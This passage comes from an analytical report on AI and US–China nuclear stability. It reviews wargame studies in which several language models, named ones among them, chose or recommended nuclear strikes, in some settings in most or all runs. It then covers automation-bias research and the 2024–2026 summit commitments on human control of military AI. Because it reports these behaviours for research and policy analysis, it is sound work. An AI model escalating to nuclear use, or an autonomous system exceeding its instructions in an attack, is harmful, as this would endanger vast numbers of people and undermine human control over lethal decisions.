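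Language can also affect a model's choices. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a board game in which they advised a nuclear-armed side against an opponent that could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. The Chinese models Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in at least 83% of runs in every language and situation. The study tested English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, but not Chinese, which PLA officers would presumably use with such a system.

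GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its behaviour varied enormously between them.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real nuclear-armed state | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead an invented superpower through a long crisis | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | The same role, with a fixed end to the game | 100% of games |
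| Touchent | Win a board game against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

Part of the difference arises because one study counted answers and another counted whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. The actual figure for all three models was 95%, so the length of the games cannot explain the whole difference. The goals, the opponents and the available moves must also matter.

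It is hard to say whether newer models are safer. GPT-4 escalated less than GPT-3.5 in the study by Rivera and colleagues, but the 2026 studies used different games, so differences in how often models used nuclear weapons may come from the game rather than the model. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested, and companies have since released stronger ones.

### How people respond to AI

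A model that plays a president in a wargame has a very different role from the decision-support systems that armed forces use. The American Maven Smart System, for example, helps identify targets and passes information to commanders, who make the decision. The danger then depends on whether people can recognize bad advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured automation bias, which is too much trust in a machine, and algorithm aversion, which is too little. Their sample was 9,000 adults in nine countries, including city dwellers in China. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

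In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, and they were less prone to automation bias. This counts against the assumption that officers will approve whatever a machine suggests.

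But the cadets were volunteers, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes, without the exhaustion or fear of a real crisis. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference but cannot prove it. PLA researchers doubt whether their own officers understand AI well enough to question it, but this remains untested because the Chinese participants in the earlier survey were civilians.

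Better technology may not solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators could therefore be least prepared to catch a rare mistake by a nuclear warning system that has worked well for years.

Distrust of automated systems can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes*, under extreme stress, rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. The same kind of distrust had averted disaster during the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

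Kahn and colleagues also question a common account of Lavender, the Israeli targeting system. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, Lavender is weaker evidence of automation bias than Ding and Jiang suggest.

Deliberately giving up human control could make a threat more believable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea on British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries against certain kinds of military help. The warning was randomly assigned to be ambiguous, explicitly nuclear with people in control, or explicitly nuclear with an automated launch system.

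Participants found both explicit threats more credible than the ambiguous one and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples also provided some evidence that automation made a nuclear threat more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent. In theory, automation adds credibility because a leader might hold back from a suicidal attack that a computer would carry out as programmed.

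Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario resembles a Chinese attempt to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Their results also give some support to Rong and Hu's view that weapons deter less when people keep the authority to fire. But they studied automated nuclear launch, which is far more extreme than drone swarms or faster command, so a conventional threat may not gain credibility in the same way.

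By contrast, Wong and colleagues' game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. The two findings are compatible because a government can show resolve either by risking its own people or by giving up some of its control, and replacing soldiers with drones under human command does neither.

Automated threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with the ambiguous threat, they made the British public see that country as more dangerous, support more military spending and become less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Members of the public also thought an accidental launch was more likely under automation than under human control, but members of Parliament did not. If Chinese and American leaders resemble those politicians, they may underestimate the risk of accidents.

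### What remains untested

None of these studies shows whether AI would make Beijing fear losing its second-strike capability. In one of Payne's scenarios, which involved fear of a first strike, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. But the scenario assumed that fear from the start, so it cannot show whether better American surveillance would cause it.

There is also little evidence on shorter decision times. Wong and colleagues observed escalation at machine speed in a conventional conflict, but none of the studies compared national leaders who had a few minutes to judge a nuclear warning with leaders who had longer. Such an experiment would also need to test whether people use the time AI saves to check the warning.

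The largest gap in this evidence concerns Chinese decision-making. Researchers tested the Chinese models in these studies with questions written in English or translated into other languages, and a model's answer for "China" is not evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' game came from many countries, but the researchers acknowledge a bias towards the American perspective. A game with American players and a scripted China can show how Americans misread the script, but it can't show how Chinese officials would read the United States, which also affects the risk of miscalculation.

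## What have Washington and Beijing done to reduce the risk?

By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. They had also promised a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to the US Treasury Secretary, the two presidents extended the principle of human control to all major military operations. None of these commitments is known to be binding, and neither government has a way to check whether the other is keeping them. Most of the detailed ideas for reducing the risk come from outside experts.

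### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The statement rejects letting a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found this scenario relatively easy to disavow but have made no formal commitment to renounce it.

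The statement doesn't cover most of what leads up to the decision. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, explains that US doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making the decision, and directing the forces to carry it out. Software could monitor the situation, draft the options and recommend one without violating the statement, as long as a person made the final choice. A president who ordered a launch because a warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles would also comply with it.

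The statement also does not cover conventional forces, although they affect nuclear decisions. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Many ordinary sensors and networks also feed, or could feed, information into the wider nuclear enterprise. Jack Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, warns that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of a crisis.

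France, the United Kingdom and the United States used broader wording in a 2022 paper for the United Nations, promising to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The paper did not mention AI, but the word "informing" would cover warning systems and decision support. The US State Department used similar language in a draft of its political declaration on military AI, but the final version did not mention nuclear weapons.

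The 2024 statement does not provide for verification, and its effect on either country's behaviour is unclear. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. By February 2026 Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by AsiaOne, saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. These observations are compatible because Saalman's includes systems at the edge of the nuclear force, where Shanahan also expected AI to spread.

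Washington can close some of the gaps without Beijing's consent. Shanahan wants American leaders to insist on being told whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options, and to commission studies of where AI in conventional systems could influence a nuclear decision. These measures would help with faulty advice and misplaced trust, because a president who knows that software produced a warning can ask what else supports it. But they would not reassure China unless Washington told Beijing about them.

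### The summits of 2026

Official contact on AI resumed under Donald Trump. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that the teams discussed AI during trade consultations.

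Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results from Xi's visit of 23 to 25 September, includes a China–US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The list does not link this memorandum to AI, but it is the item most relevant to misread military signals.

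The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology "super intelligence". Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese list refers to AI. Neither text defines what counts as an incident, and agreement on that matters more than the difference in names.

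*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) also reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts in its report valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

The two governments were slow to give details. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would begin and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent department", according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the talks would cover rapid warnings, human oversight and ways to assess advanced models before their release, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).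 A week later, no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Bessent described the agreement correctly, it goes well beyond the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional war.

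The official Chinese account is less specific. Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump", 2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI security risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. It does not mention military operations. It also reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but uses the phrase for relations as a whole, including trade and Taiwan, rather than for the nuclear balance.

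Bessent may still be right despite the omission, because the commitment he described fits China's stated position. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. But the only public evidence for the commitment is one American official's television interview, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the commitment would work.

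Much depends on what "major" and "involved" mean. An officer who approves a drone swarm's mission in the morning is involved in whatever the swarm does that afternoon. A single drone swerving towards a destroyer is not a major operation, but it could start a crisis. By Rong and Hu's reasoning, a strict promise would also reduce the deterrent effect China wants from AI.

Web searches turn up no report of a separate AI Dialogue session in November. The session may have taken place without publicity, or the Shenzhen summit may have been the promised exchange. The South Korean news agency Yonhap had interpreted the American fact sheet in the second way. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

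### What experts propose

About two weeks before the Washington summit, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) paired an American essay by Melanie Sisson of Brookings with a Chinese one by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Their proposals respond to the danger that AI interference with a nuclear command network would leave leaders only minutes to react.

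Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or be taken over by a hacker, and the victim could struggle to tell the resulting attack from one that was ordered. If both governments followed the rule, unauthorized attacks should become rarer. The drawback is that a government that trusted the rule would have more reason to assume that any attack it suffered was deliberate.

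Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Energy, finance and healthcare would also be protected. Jiang also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement shows why a shared definition is needed.

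Jiang's third idea, a military hotline for AI incidents, addresses both ambiguous signals and short decision times. Suppose one country's defensive software detects suspicious activity and responds automatically. The other country's systems register the response as an attack, and its commanders prepare to retaliate. The first country could call to explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. This would work only if the call reached the commanders before they acted and they believed the explanation.

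The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved later that month resembles this hotline but may not connect the same people. Jiang wants a line between the militaries, while Bessent, who runs the Treasury, has described the official channel as a way for either side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Such a warning might help if a commercial AI agent broke into a Chinese network, but it might not reach a naval commander in the Taiwan Strait in time.

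The American scholar Erica Lonergan suggests judging the new dialogue as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps, such as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, that reduce the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other and helping them communicate. Lonergan notes that the proposed dialogue and channel would not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of power or include enforcement and verification. They are easier to accept because neither side gives up a weapon, but either side can ignore them in a crisis, when they matter most.

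Perry World House started a project in November 2026 to find measures that address both AI and nuclear weapons. Traditional arms control has stalled. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the project's founders doubt that traditional arms control can be adapted to three nuclear peers. They think concern about AI could help revive nuclear diplomacy, and they want proposals that Beijing would accept.

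The project's premise is that AI affects war more through organizations' training, doctrine and routines than through what any one model can do. The project is therefore most relevant to the risks of faulty advice and misplaced trust, which depend on how officers learn to use a system. For example, each military could promise to test its decision-support software to a published standard before using it in a nuclear exercise. The project does not propose this measure, which is inferred from its approach.

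Hotlines and notifications do little to ease China's fear of losing its second-strike capability. American officials can use a hotline to explain a strange event in a computer network, but they cannot use it to persuade Beijing that American sensors are unable to find its missile launchers. Jiang's red line against autonomous attacks on nuclear command would help a little, though it would still allow an attack that a human ordered.

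### Obstacles to a stronger agreement

Both governments expect AI to bring military advantages that they do not want to give up in an agreement. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. Perry World House adds that states like to keep their options open while a technology is new, and that rapid change could soon make an agreement obsolete. It considers the second concern overstated, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly.

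Verification is difficult because software is harder to inspect than missiles, as Ding and Jiang point out, and because an inspection would mean opening classified systems to a rival. Perry World House suggests that AI's commercial origins offer a partial solution. Many standards and testing practices are already public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing military programmes. However, adopting a shared standard would not prove that an army follows it in wartime.

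Greater openness also has different drawbacks for the two sides. Bessent said the dialogue aimed to move "from opaque to more transparency". Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China long relied on secrecy to protect a much smaller nuclear force, so the prospect of giving Washington that insight is a reason for Beijing to say little.

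China's public complaint is about access to technology, and it argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, Mao Ning was asked about an American supply-chain agreement with nine other countries and objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, according to China News Service (2026). That day, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent insists that competition will not affect the understanding on military AI. Beijing may find the two harder to separate if Washington asks about China's AI while trying to slow its development.

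In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His position leaves room for a bilateral arrangement but makes a wider treaty unlikely while he is in office.

American experts also doubt that a hotline would work, because an earlier one failed in February 2023, when Chinese officials refused to answer their American counterparts' calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Junior officers have little power to act on their own, and leaders would have only minutes in the scenario that worries Sisson and Jiang.

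The two governments also assign responsibility for AI differently. China's Foreign Ministry handles it in its arms control department, alongside nuclear weapons and missiles. Washington divides it among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and others, while the Treasury Secretary has been the public face of the talks.

Kelly and colleagues argue that the two countries need to make a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Practice could ease the problem Freeman describes if leaders used it to approve certain messages in advance. A duty officer could then report that an incident was under investigation without waiting for Beijing to decide what it meant.
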